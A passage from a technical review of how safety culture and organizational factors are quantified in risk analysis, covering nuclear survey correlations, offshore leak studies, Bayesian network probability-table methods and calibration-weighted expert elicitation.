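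Problem identification, decision making, learning and communication appear in both lists in some form. The later list has no separate trait for time urgency, centralization, resource allocation or personnel selection. Risk analysts lose useful variables as a result, because a company can decide to change these things and an outsider can check some of them in its records. The change makes more sense for inspectors. The industry had asked for the regulator's inspections and the companies' own assessments to use the same terms. From December 2011, the NRC held public workshops to agree on a common language for safety culture, which is a different aim from finding the variables that best predict failures.

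### Culture and climate

The most widely used definition of organizational culture is Edgar Schein's: a pattern of shared basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems and now teaches to new members as the correct way to think. Safety culture is the part of organizational culture that concerns safety. Assumptions are hard to observe, so most researchers ask employees how much they think their organization values safety. Many call the result safety climate, although some treat safety climate and safety culture as equivalent.

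Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007), in *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, distinguishes culture from climate. In her theory, culture affects an organization's structure and safety practices, which in turn affect the climate. If she is right, a survey measures climate, the last step in this sequence, and a company could improve its scores by changing a few visible practices without changing its assumptions.

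Experience on the Norwegian railways supports this distinction. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports that questionnaires and interviews gave different results in a 2010 assessment of the national rail administration, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. The administration put significant effort into fixing the weaknesses, but a follow-up study in 2011 suggested that these efforts suffered from the same organizational shortcomings they were meant to fix.

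### Arrows from theory and arrows from text

A Bayesian network also needs arrows between culture and the other factors. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi complained that without agreed principles, all models of organizational risk "look equally good, or equally poor". Her alternative, Socio-Technical Risk Analysis (SoTeRiA), bases the arrows on theories of how organizations work. The analyst starts with the accident scenarios in an ordinary PRA and identifies the tasks that affect them, such as maintenance. The analyst then models the work process for each task and the performance of the teams that carry it out. The last step is to add the practices, climate and culture that influence those teams, along with outside conditions such as regulation and business pressure. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi first applied the framework to airline maintenance.

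Theory gives each arrow a direction, which a correlation can't, but not the probabilities. In *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*, Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues obtain these partly from text. Their tool DT-BASE breaks a SoTeRiA factor into more detailed causes and uses academic articles, industry procedures and regulatory standards to make a first estimate of the probabilities. A second tool, DT-SITE, extracts data from a particular plant's event records and updates the estimate using Bayes' theorem. The team demonstrated the approach on a nuclear plant's training programme, which affects the experience and training factor in human reliability analysis.

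The result of such an update depends on the weight given to the published texts. Suppose the texts alone give a probability of 0.3 that training is inadequate, and six of ten relevant reports from the plant point to inadequate training. If the texts count as much as 50 observations, the new estimate is (15 + 6) ÷ 60 = 0.35. If they count as much as 5, it is (1.5 + 6) ÷ 15 = 0.5. The plant's reports are also limited, because they describe training only when something went wrong.

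Cheng, Doberstein and Mosleh (2026), in *LLM-Based Extraction of Causal Relationships among Organizational Factors*, used a language model for a similar search. Experts first defined 19 organizational factors and 38 causal links between them, such as the link from leadership to group climate. The model, GPT-5-mini, then searched 266 publications from nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and other fields for passages supporting any of these links, and had to give an excerpt and a justification for each. It produced 1,538 instances, of which 1,482 matched one of the 38 links, and every link had at least one. The influence of information exchange on decisions had the most instances (116), followed by the influence of training on knowledge and abilities (106). The influence of decisions on leadership had only one.

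Cheng and colleagues warn that these counts are not effect sizes or conditional probabilities, partly because several publications may repeat the same theory or cite the same study. Researchers also write more about some subjects than others, and training is easy to study. The warning fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which recommends "frequency-based importance rankings" to help build a Bayesian network. A link with 116 instances may be more likely to exist than one with ten, but it could still be weaker.

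The 96.4 per cent share of matching instances shows only that the model used the labels it was given, not that it applied them accurately. In one matching instance, the model cited an excerpt about a faster process that would help research keep up with technology as evidence that company policy affects decisions. A human reviewer rejected it. The definitions are also loose. The synonyms for leadership include supervision, oversight, management and command, so a night-shift supervisor's carelessness and a chief executive's priorities can both count as evidence for the same arrow.

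The search was unlikely to produce evidence against the experts' network, because the model was asked to find support for links already on the list. A stricter test would include some links that the experts think are false. If the model also found thirty passages supporting each of those, then thirty passages would be weak evidence for a link on the original list.

### A survey of almost every US nuclear plant

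The most thorough test of whether measured culture predicts failures comes from the US nuclear industry. In the summer of 2010, a survey invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to rate statements about safety on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals. It produced 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the country. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared each site's average score with its record in the same year and the next. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems:

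| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation has to be about −0.25 or stronger to be statistically significant. Morrow and colleagues used eleven measures, and 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Several of the measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent. Some measures also depend on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who may know a plant's reputation. Shutdowns and chemical impurities don't depend on that judgement, so the relationship is probably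 real.

The survey was much better for comparing plants than for describing individuals' views. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's answers came from differences between plants, and the rest from differences among people at the same plant. Averaging about 46 answers per plant removes much of this noise, but the plant averages typically differ from the industry average by only about 0.2 points.

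Differences this small can depend on who answers the survey. According to *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, managers almost always view safety culture more positively than the people they manage. Suppose managers score it 0.8 points higher and make up 10 per cent of respondents at one plant and 30 per cent at another. The second plant's average will be 0.16 points higher even if the two cultures are identical.

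### From a correlation to a multiplier

The correlation of −0.27 between survey scores and shutdowns in the following year means that the scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in shutdowns (0.27² = 0.073). This sounds negligible, but a PRA needs a ratio of failure rates. In 2010 the sites had 1.05 unplanned shutdowns on average, adjusted for operating time, with a standard deviation of 1.27. (The mean and standard deviation printed for shutdowns in 2011 are identical to those for a different measure, apparently by mistake.) If the correlation of −0.27 applied to a year like 2010, a site with a score one standard deviation below average would have

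1.05 + 0.27 × 1.27 = 1.39 shutdowns,

and a site one standard deviation above average would have 0.71. The site with the weaker score would therefore have twice as many.

A correlation that explains 7 per cent of the variation can correspond to a factor of two because most of the variation in rare events is due to chance. If shutdowns occur at random, chance alone gives their number a variance about equal to its mean, which was 1.05. The observed variance was 1.27² = 1.61, so even a perfect measure of all the differences between the plants could explain only about a third of it.

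The factor of two is very uncertain, however. With 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.02 and −0.49, which corresponds to a ratio between 1.05 and almost 4. The factor also applies only to shutdowns, which start accident scenarios. An analyst would still need to know whether the pumps and valves that respond to a shutdown fail more often at the same plants.

The correlation also does not show that culture causes shutdowns. Employees may think less of their plant's safety after several shutdowns. Morrow and colleagues found that correlations tended to be stronger in the year of the survey than in the year after, as one would expect if events affect opinions. If a third of the variation in shutdowns persists from year to year, the 2010 correlation of −0.37 would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.13 in 2011, half the size of the one they observed. They did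 not adjust the later figures for each plant's earlier record, and they state that their data cannot establish causation.

### One variable or nine

Morrow and colleagues also divided the survey into nine factors. These are not ideal as separate nodes in a Bayesian network, because they overlap so much that their effects are difficult to tell apart. The scores for management commitment and decision making, for example, have a correlation of 0.93.

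Of all the factors, training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but in 2011 its correlation was only −0.09. The published statistics imply that only about 40 per cent of the variation in the plants' training scores reflected real differences between plants, while the rest depended on which employees answered. An analyst who had built a model on the 2010 figures would have told plants to concentrate on training to prevent shutdowns, but the 2011 data would barely have supported that advice.

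Together, the nine factors accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in shutdowns in 2010, but with this many sites, nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15 per cent. After the usual correction for the number of factors, the figure falls to 12 per cent, slightly less than the overall score accounts for alone. With the other eight factors held constant, sites that scored higher on prioritizing safety had more safety complaints to the NRC. Prioritizing safety is unlikely to cause complaints, and such odd results are common when variables overlap.

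The factor for personal responsibility was the least useful because it hardly distinguished one plant from another. Nearly everyone said it was their own job to raise safety concerns, and the average answer was 6.54 out of 7.

### Injuries, medical errors and gas leaks

Other industries show correlations of similar size. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis in which the average correlation between an organization's safety climate and its injury rate was −0.24 across 11 studies. In another meta-analysis, of individuals' involvement in accidents, the relationship with climate was stronger in the six studies that measured climate before the accidents (0.35) than in the 25 that used past accidents (0.22). This is some evidence against the idea that the relationship exists only because accidents worsen people's opinions of safety.

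But injuries may be the wrong outcome for a PRA, because a plant can be good at preventing falls and bad at maintaining its emergency pumps. In the nuclear survey, injuries were the only one of the eleven measures that did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. Correlations with employees' safe behaviour are higher, between 0.43 and 0.61, but in those studies the employees reported on their own behaviour, so people who tend to answer favourably would score high on both measures.

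Simsekler and Qazi (2020), in *Adoption of a Data-Driven Bayesian Belief Network Investigating Organizational Factors*, face the same difficulty with staff surveys in British hospitals. They related eight factors to the share of staff reporting errors or near misses that could have harmed patients. The correlation was −0.22 for safety culture, but −0.49 for freedom from bullying and harassment and −0.58 for staff health and well-being. Exhausted or bullied staff may make more mistakes, and they may also remember more of them when they fill in a questionnaire. The data can't separate these explanations because the factors and the errors come from the same survey.

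Gas leaks on offshore platforms are a better outcome measure, because a leak can start a major accident and does not depend on the mood of survey respondents. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) used 2,188 survey responses from an oil and gas company with 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks in the 12 months after the survey, and the scores explained more of the variation than technical indicators did. These installations had also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) found significant correlations between safety climate and leaks across the Norwegian industry, after several earlier attempts had been inconclusive.

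These studies support using climate scores to predict which installations will leak more. They give weaker support for including a causal arrow from climate to leaks in a PRA. For example, an old platform may have both worn flanges that leak every year and a pessimistic crew, and a campaign to improve attitudes would not fix the flanges.

### Snorre A and the problem of one platform

A manager also wants to know whether a survey can warn of a disaster on a particular platform. In 2004 the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre A platform, and a cloud of gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) attribute the near-disaster to a culture of optimizing business performance, in which safety-critical work had become entangled.

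Employees on the platform had answered a safety culture survey in 2003, the year before the blowout. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the survey results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout to judge whether such surveys have predictive value. This comparison is more direct than a correlation across an industry, but hindsight complicates it, because only the investigators knew that a blowout had occurred. If the two accounts disagree, the survey may have missed a weakness, or the investigators may have found one because they were looking for it.

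*Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) reduced the influence of hindsight by using only climate data collected before three serious close calls on Norwegian installations. The climate score a year earlier was below the industry average in only one of the three cases. Changes in the scores over time were so small that managers would probably not have acted on them. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

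This is consistent with the studies of leaks, because climate scores can correlate moderately with failures across an industry without reliably identifying problems at a single site. With a correlation of −0.27, about three in ten installations with failure records two standard deviations worse than average would still have better-than-average climate scores. A company with thirty platforms could reasonably use the scores to decide where to inspect first, but it could not treat a good score as evidence that a particular platform is safe.

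### How large an organizational effect could be

Failure records offer another way to approach the question, without a survey. If some plants' equipment fails much more often than others', the difference limits how much of an effect the organization can have on those failures. Peters and colleagues show records for two kinds of equipment, each at four plants:

| Equipment | Plant | Failures / demands | Rate relative to industry average |
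|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-operated valves | First | 0 / 7,044 | 0 |
| | Second | 1 / 11,639 | 0.1 |
| | Third | 14 / 3,844 | 4.8 |
| | Fourth | 18 / 7,072 | 3.3 |
| Standby turbine-driven pumps | First | 0 / 1,413 | 0 |
| | Second | 0 / 551 | 0 |
| | Third | 8 / 244 | 6.1 |
| | Fourth | 9 / 359 | 4.6 |

The industry averages are 554 failures in 725,900 demands for the valves and 144 in 26,582 for the pumps. Chance can't plausibly explain the high valve rates. At the average rate, the third plant would have had about three failures instead of fourteen, and fourteen or more would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 cases.

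These ratios of three to six are below the factor of ten that API 581 and BORA, the scoring methods from the process and offshore industries, assign to the worst management. The ratios also reflect every other difference between the plants, such as the age, design and surroundings of the equipment, so poor management raised the failure rates by less than the full ratio, unless better conditions elsewhere at these plants hide part of its effect. The records are too short to show how good the best plants are, because one more failure would change their rates considerably.

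Peters and colleagues caution that differences in voluntary reporting could also produce such a pattern. This problem is especially serious for studies of safety culture, because a good culture is supposed to include a willingness to report problems. Suppose that valves fail once in 1,000 demands at a plant that reports 90 per cent of failures, and twice in 1,000 at a plant that reports 30 per cent. The recorded rates are 0.9 and 0.6 per 1,000, so the plant with more failures appears more reliable. If openness and reliability tend to go together, the records understate the effect of culture and can even make it appear reversed.

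A more important question for a PRA is whether the plants with unreliable valves also have unreliable pumps. Peters and colleagues suggest investigating such correlations, but their example does not identify the plants. Pooling the two bad records for each kind of equipment gives failure probabilities of about 0.0029 for a valve and 0.028 for a pump. If both applied to one plant, the probability that the two fail on the same occasion would be

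0.0029 × 0.028 = 0.00008,

about twenty times the product of the industry averages, even if the failures at that plant were independent.

Failure rates estimated from a plant's own records already include much of the effect of its safety culture. Multiplying them by a further factor for poor culture would count the same weakness twice. A culture score is more useful where the plant has few records, as with rare human errors in an emergency.

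### When caution adds to the danger

In the numerical models, a better safety culture makes every failure less likely. Son (2016), in *A Study of Safety Culture Assessment Framework for Process Industries*, cites a simple qualitative formula in which risk is consequence times frequency, divided by safety culture. Son's own model is a Bayesian network of a gas release, in which invented survey scores change the probabilities in a fault tree and an event tree. In real incidents, however, concern for safety has sometimes had an uncertain effect on the risk to the public, or has increased it.

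Siu, Gifford and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events*, describe how caution helped the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida when Hurricane Andrew struck it on 24 August 1992. The plant's commitments to the NRC required it to begin shutting down only two hours before hurricane-force winds were expected. The staff estimated that they would need eight hours and started the evening before. The storm came two hours early, and the second reactor reached hot shutdown 35 minutes before the eye passed over the plant.

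Keeping staff indoors protected them but left them without a clear picture of the site. Instruments had failed and communications with the outside were down, so it was hard to tell even whether the storm had subsided. Staff had to clean the strainers every hour to keep debris from blocking the service water intake, and this work may have exposed them to danger. A stricter rule about staying indoors would have protected those workers but could have left the plant without cooling water. The staff kept both reactors safe.

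Peters and colleagues list two more cases. At the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin in 2000, concern for workers' safety led to a reactor trip, an abrupt shutdown. At Blayais in France in December 1999, caution about the year-2000 computer problem led to a non-standard shutdown. A storm that month flooded parts of the Blayais plant and disabled emergency pumps at two reactors.

An analyst could represent such conflicts by treating concern for workers separately from concern for the public, and letting concern for workers raise the probability of some failures and lower that of others. Peters and colleagues ask whether this change would be enough, or whether organizational factors can also create accident scenarios missing from the PRA. A multiplier changes the probability of an event already in the model, so it can't add a scenario the analyst hasn't thought of.

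Following rules can have mixed effects as well. On Snorre A, the crew shut down production and cut the main power, as procedure required. The 35 or so people who stayed on board then broke several safety regulations to regain control of the well. They restored the power and, after several attempts, pumped in enough drilling mud to stop the blowout. A model that treats every violation as a failure would have counted these violations as failures, even though they helped stop the blowout.

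## How expert judgement becomes a probability table

A Bayesian network of an organization needs far more probabilities than accident records can supply, so experts provide most of them. If a node and its five parents (the nodes whose arrows point to it) have three states each, the node's table has 243 rows, one for each combination of the parents' states. Experts give two probabilities for each row, and the third follows because the row adds up to 1. A single node therefore needs 486 answers, which would take about 16 hours at two minutes each.

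Even much smaller tables can take experts too long to fill in. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) mentions a study of British pollinators whose organizers limited each parent variable to two states so that ten experts could finish in time. Experts can also contradict themselves when they answer long lists of questions. *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks with ranked nodes method* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) cites a case on electronic components in which assessing every entry separately led to an inconsistent table.

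Analysts can shrink a table by grouping the parents. *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses* (Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang, 2014) models harmful actions by reactor operators using eight factors, which would have required 1,296 rows. It groups four factors into a node for how easily operators could verify that an action was wrong, and two into a node for the action's apparent benefits and dangers, which leaves about a hundred rows. The drawback is that the factors in a group can affect the error only through the group's overall state. Even a hundred rows are a lot for experts to estimate, so analysts usually ask them a few questions and calculate the rest of the table from the answers.

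### One node, several tables

For example, a node might represent whether a technician carries out a check properly, with the states "fully", "partly" and "not". Its parents are time pressure (low, medium or high) and training (good, adequate or poor), so its table has nine rows. In this invented example, the experts say that the probabilities of the three states are 80, 19 and 1 per cent in the best conditions and 1, 19 and 80 per cent in the worst. They also say that training matters twice as much as time pressure. The analyst needs the row for a well-trained technician under high time pressure.

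The ranked nodes method, which Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero introduced, places all states on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). With three states, the midpoints are 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6. The parents' weighted average gives the centre of the distribution for the check:

μ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 1/3 × 5/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 0.39.

The analyst draws a normal curve around this value, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and reads the three probabilities from the area under the curve over each third of the scale. (The full method averages over many points in each parent's interval instead of using the midpoint.) A standard deviation of 0.171 closely reproduces the experts' best and worst rows and gives 37, 58 and 5 per cent for the missing row.

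Interpolation starts from the rows that the experts did supply. The InterBeta method describes each row by a beta distribution, the same family that Risk_OMT uses for uncertain grades, and moves its two parameters in a straight line from the best row to the worst:

a = (1 − W) × a(best) + W × a(worst), and likewise for b.

Here a = 1 and b = 4 fit the best row, and a = 4 and b = 1 fit the worst. High time pressure has a third of the total weight, so W is 1/3, which gives a = 2 and b = 3. Dividing the range of this distribution into three equal parts gives probabilities of 41, 48 and 11 per cent. Some older methods skip the distributions and average the rows' probabilities directly, which here would give the best row a weight of 2/3 and the worst a weight of 1/3.

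| Method | High pressure, good training (fully / partly / not) | Medium pressure, adequate training (fully / partly / not) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked nodes | 37 / 58 / 5 | 16 / 67 / 16 |
| InterBeta | 41 / 48 / 11 | 23 / 53 / 23 |
| Averaging the two rows | 54 / 19 / 27 | 41 / 19 / 41 |

The table shows percentages, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding. The same three answers give a 5, 11 or 27 per cent chance that a well-trained technician in a hurry fails to do the check, depending on how the table is filled in. Using ranked nodes means assuming that middling conditions produce a middling check. Averaging the rows means assuming that the technician sometimes works as in the best conditions and sometimes as in the worst. The experts could settle which assumption is right by saying whether a technician under pressure does part of the check or skips it.

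Ranked nodes also require the child's middle state to be the most likely when all its parents are in their middle states. If the experts believe that an adequately trained technician under medium pressure usually does the whole check, no choice of weights or spread will reproduce their view, as Laitila and Virtanen point out. The analyst then has to redefine the states or build the table in parts. A separate problem arises when one bad condition is enough to spoil the check, in which case the analyst can use a weighted maximum instead of the average.

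Experts may not know what a weight means. Blomaard and colleagues know of no structured procedure for obtaining the weights in InterBeta. For ranked nodes, Laitila and Virtanen ask experts an easier question, such as which two states of the check are most likely when training is poor and everything else is at its best. Software then finds the weights that fit the answers.

### When causes act separately

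A noisy-OR suits a node with two states, such as a check that the technician either does properly or does not. The analyst asks for the probability pᵢ that each bad condition would by itself spoil the check, plus a probability p₀ that it fails for any other reason. Then

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…,

with one bracket for each condition that is present. If p₀ is 0.01, high time pressure has 0.05 and poor training has 0.20, the probability with both is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.25. Five parents with two states each need six answers instead of 32.

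The noisy-OR formula assumes that each condition acts separately, so it cannot represent conditions whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects. Safety analysts worry most about this kind of interaction. In the small chemical plant, an operator who was both tired and badly trained missed 15 per cent of alarms, but a noisy-OR based on the other three rows of that table would give 2.5 per cent.

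Formulas from Laitila and Virtanen give the following numbers of expert answers for the node with five parents, when the node and its parents each have three states. Noisy-MAX extends noisy-OR to more than two states. In functional interpolation, the expert fills in a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst states.

| Method | Answers needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every row separately | 486 | None |
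| Ranked nodes | 6 | One rule and one spread apply to all rows |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 9 | All rows lie on a line from best to worst |
| Noisy-MAX | 20 | Each parent acts separately |
| Functional interpolation | 64 | Change is even between the elicited rows |

### Comparisons of the methods

*Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016) compares five methods for use in human reliability analysis, including ranked nodes, functional interpolation and the formula that Røed and colleagues applied to the leaking flange. It tests on two simple examples whether each method can represent strong influences, interactions between factors, and rows that differ in how uncertain they are. Functional interpolation had the fewest problems, but the number of rows it needs doubles with each added parent.

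A worked example in *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification* (Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang, 2015) shows where functional interpolation gets its advantage. The parents are the quality of the operator's interface and the complexity of the task. The child is the error probability, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) where each step is a factor of ten. Going from the best interface to the worst raises the average from 1.2 to 4.8 for a very simple task, but only from 3.5 to 4.7 for a very complex one. A plain weighted average can't reproduce this difference because it gives the interface the same weight in both cases. Functional interpolation keeps it because the experts supplied all four corner rows. However, it has no information about the rows in between, where, in the presentation's words, "anything goes within the anchors".

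Ranked nodes are less accurate at the extremes. In their 2014 model of operator errors, Podofillini and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error to match 26 real events that analysts had already assessed. The model did well for events of intermediate severity, but it overestimated the pressure towards error where that was very low and underestimated it where it was extremely high. Each level on their scale changes the error probability by a factor of 3.7, so underestimating by one level at the top gives a certain error a probability of only about a quarter. Risk analysts care most about these high-pressure situations. The test was also lenient, because the team had tuned the model on the same events.

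Blomaard and colleagues ran a larger comparison outside safety engineering. They took 34 tables that experts had filled in completely, on bees, food security and polar bears, and used software to find the settings that brought each method's table closest to the experts' table. In the largest table, with 72 rows, ranked nodes gave the same most likely state as the experts in 57 per cent of rows, and InterBeta with parent weights did so in 76 per cent. They recommend InterBeta because its accuracy is good and experts have to answer few questions.

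On accuracy alone, their detailed results favour functional interpolation, as Mkrtchyan and colleagues' comparison did. With beta distributions, it came closer to the original than InterBeta with parent weights in 20 of the 23 tables on food security and polar bears. In the bee tables, it needs every row as input, so it reproduces them automatically. All of these figures overstate the shortcuts' accuracy, because the software chose the settings using the complete table, which an expert choosing weights doesn't have. Asking experts for the corner rows seems worth the effort for a node with two or three parents, but with five parents some stronger assumption is hard to avoid.

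### Putting the questions to a group

Whichever method the analyst chooses, experts will give different answers. In a Delphi process, each expert answers alone, sees information about the others' answers and revises over further rounds. The analyst then averages the final answers with equal weights. *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment* (Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues, 2016) describes a partly automated online version for building Bayesian networks.

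In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first study the question and answer privately. They then see everyone's answers without names, discuss the reasons with a facilitator, and give a second private answer. The analyst combines these second answers. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) explains that the protocol often uses four questions for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best estimate, and how confident the expert is that the interval contains the truth. An expert might say that between 5 and 30 of 100 checks fail under high time pressure, with a best estimate of 12 and 80 per cent confidence in the interval. The best estimate goes into the table, and the interval shows how uncertain the entry is.

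Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts and weights them by the results. Each expert answers ten or more calibration questions, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For every quantity, the expert states a value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which in the long run should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. If N is the number of questions, p stands for these four shares and s for the shares that the expert actually achieved, the analyst calculates

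2N × [s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)].

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfectly accurate percentiles would get a result at least this large by chance, according to the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower intervals. It is calculated for each question as the sum of p × ln(p ÷ r) over the four ranges, where r is the share of the whole scale that each range covers, and then averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if their calibration is below a cut-off.

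Suppose three experts answer ten questions about percentages. For expert A, one true answer lies in the lowest range, four in each of the middle ranges and one in the highest. The formula gives

20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)] = 0.89,

and chance would produce at least this much 83 per cent of the time. For simplicity, each expert's intervals are equally informative on all ten questions.

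| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Typical percentiles | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 5, 15, 25 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 10, 14, 18 | 2.00 | 0.004 |

Expert C sounds the most precise, but six of the ten true answers fell outside C's intervals, which should have contained nine. Equal weights would give C a third of the influence. Here C has almost none, and a cut-off of 0.05 would remove the rest. Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that calibration is meant to dominate, while information decides between experts who are about equally well calibrated. The cut-off helps make honesty the best strategy in the long run. Analysts usually set it at the level that gives the combined distribution the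 best score.

The difference between A and B is less reliable. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give an example in which an expert's score falls from 0.83 to 0.39 because four of the expert's medians are exactly right and the formula counts an exact hit as below the median. They advise against reading much into the difference between two scores when both are above about 0.05. But the weights are calculated from these scores, so a score of 0.83 still counts about twice as much as 0.39.

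A further problem with organizational nodes is that hardly anyone knows the true answers to questions like those in the table. Analysts have applied the classical model to errors by flight crews and air traffic controllers, so suitable questions about people exist. But a row in a table concerns how one thing depends on another, and Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between them. An expert who earns a high weight by accurately estimating how many leaks occurred last year may be a poor judge of how much time pressure contributes to them.

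### What counts as "poor"?

Weighting the experts' estimates is of little use if the experts are answering different questions. Suppose one expert takes "poor training" to mean that technicians have missed a refresher course, and estimates that they omit 10 per cent of checks. Another takes it to mean that they never learned the procedure, and estimates 40 per cent. Both may be right about the technicians they have in mind, but their average, 25 per cent, describes neither group. Calibration questions won't reveal the misunderstanding, because the analyst chooses questions with definite answers.

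"Poor safety culture" is a much harder case. The NRC has used the term in two senses, and no measurement marks the point at which a safety culture becomes poor. One expert may picture a site where managers punish complaints, and another a site where people are friendly but don't read the procedures. If the auditor who later grades a real site pictures something else, the model will use probabilities that the experts estimated for a different kind of site.

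Discussion helps to some extent, and *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) lists resolving different interpretations of the questions as one of its purposes in IDEA. Hanea and Nane recommend testing the questions beforehand on one or two specialists who will not be on the panel. But if the experts agree on a meaning and nobody writes it down, the auditor still has to guess what they meant.

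The remedy is to define each state by something an auditor can check. Podofillini and colleagues do this for the child node in their interface example, where a "high" error probability means between 0.032 and 0.32. Parent nodes need equally precise definitions. The table below replaces safety culture with two narrower nodes, and all its thresholds are invented.

| Node | Good state | Poor state |
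|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Under 5% of last quarter's checks started late | Over 20% started late |
| Training | At least 90% of those doing the check passed a practical test within a year | Under 60% passed |
| Priority of safety over production | No start-up in the past year with a required check missing | Two or more such start-ups |
| Response to concerns | At least 90% of reported concerns answered in writing within 30 days | Under half answered |

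Intermediate states would cover the values in between. The analyst can now ask experts how many of 100 checks would fail at a site where over 20 per cent of checks start late and under 60 per cent of technicians have passed the test. The experts may still disagree, but they will all be estimating failures for the same site.

Anchors capture only part of what people mean by safety culture, and a company that knows the thresholds can meet them by making the practical test easier or answering concerns with a form letter. The share of concerns that managers answer is a less ambiguous anchor than the number reported, because a good culture may increase reporting. The company can test the definitions by having two auditors grade the same ten sites separately, then rewrite any definition on which they often differ. Once the auditors' grades mostly agree, the company can count failed checks at sites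 in each state and compare the results with the rows that the experts filled in.

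## How accurate expert probabilities have proved

Experts can give wrong answers even when clear definitions make the question precise. Researchers have compared experts' probabilities with outcomes on a large scale in two settings. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, which have known answers, and he and others collected these questions from dozens of studies that used the model. In nuclear power, teams of analysts predicted how often reactor crews would fail at particular tasks, and researchers compared the predictions with the crews' performance in a simulator.

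### Experts on questions with known answers

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyses 33 studies that governments, foundations and other clients commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions from their own field. The subjects ranged from volcanic eruptions to grants for child health insurance. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extends the collection to 49 studies with 516 experts.

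Only 133 of the 516 experts, about one in four, passed a statistical test of calibration at the usual 5 per cent level. If all had been perfectly calibrated, about 490 would have passed. The test is lenient. By the formula in the previous section, an expert who answers ten questions can pass even if only six of the true answers fall inside intervals that should contain nine.

In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times that of the worst expert on the same panel. This ratio overstates how much the experts differed, because the score falls very fast with each miss, meaning a true answer outside the expert's interval. With ten questions, eight misses instead of two can lower the score by a factor of about 160,000.

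A simple average of the panel's probability distributions did far better than most of the individual experts. It passed the test in 32 of the 33 studies, because averaging the distributions of experts who disagree produces a wide distribution that is more likely to include the true value. But analysts often average the experts' lower bounds, medians and upper bounds instead, which is easier, and those averages failed the test in 18 of the 33 studies. If one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their bounds gives an interval from 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely.

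The same choice affects the best estimates that go into a probability table. In the 49 studies, the median of the averaged distribution typically had an error about a fifth smaller than that of the average of the experts' medians. An analyst can get this improvement without testing the experts.

### Does it pay to weight the experts?

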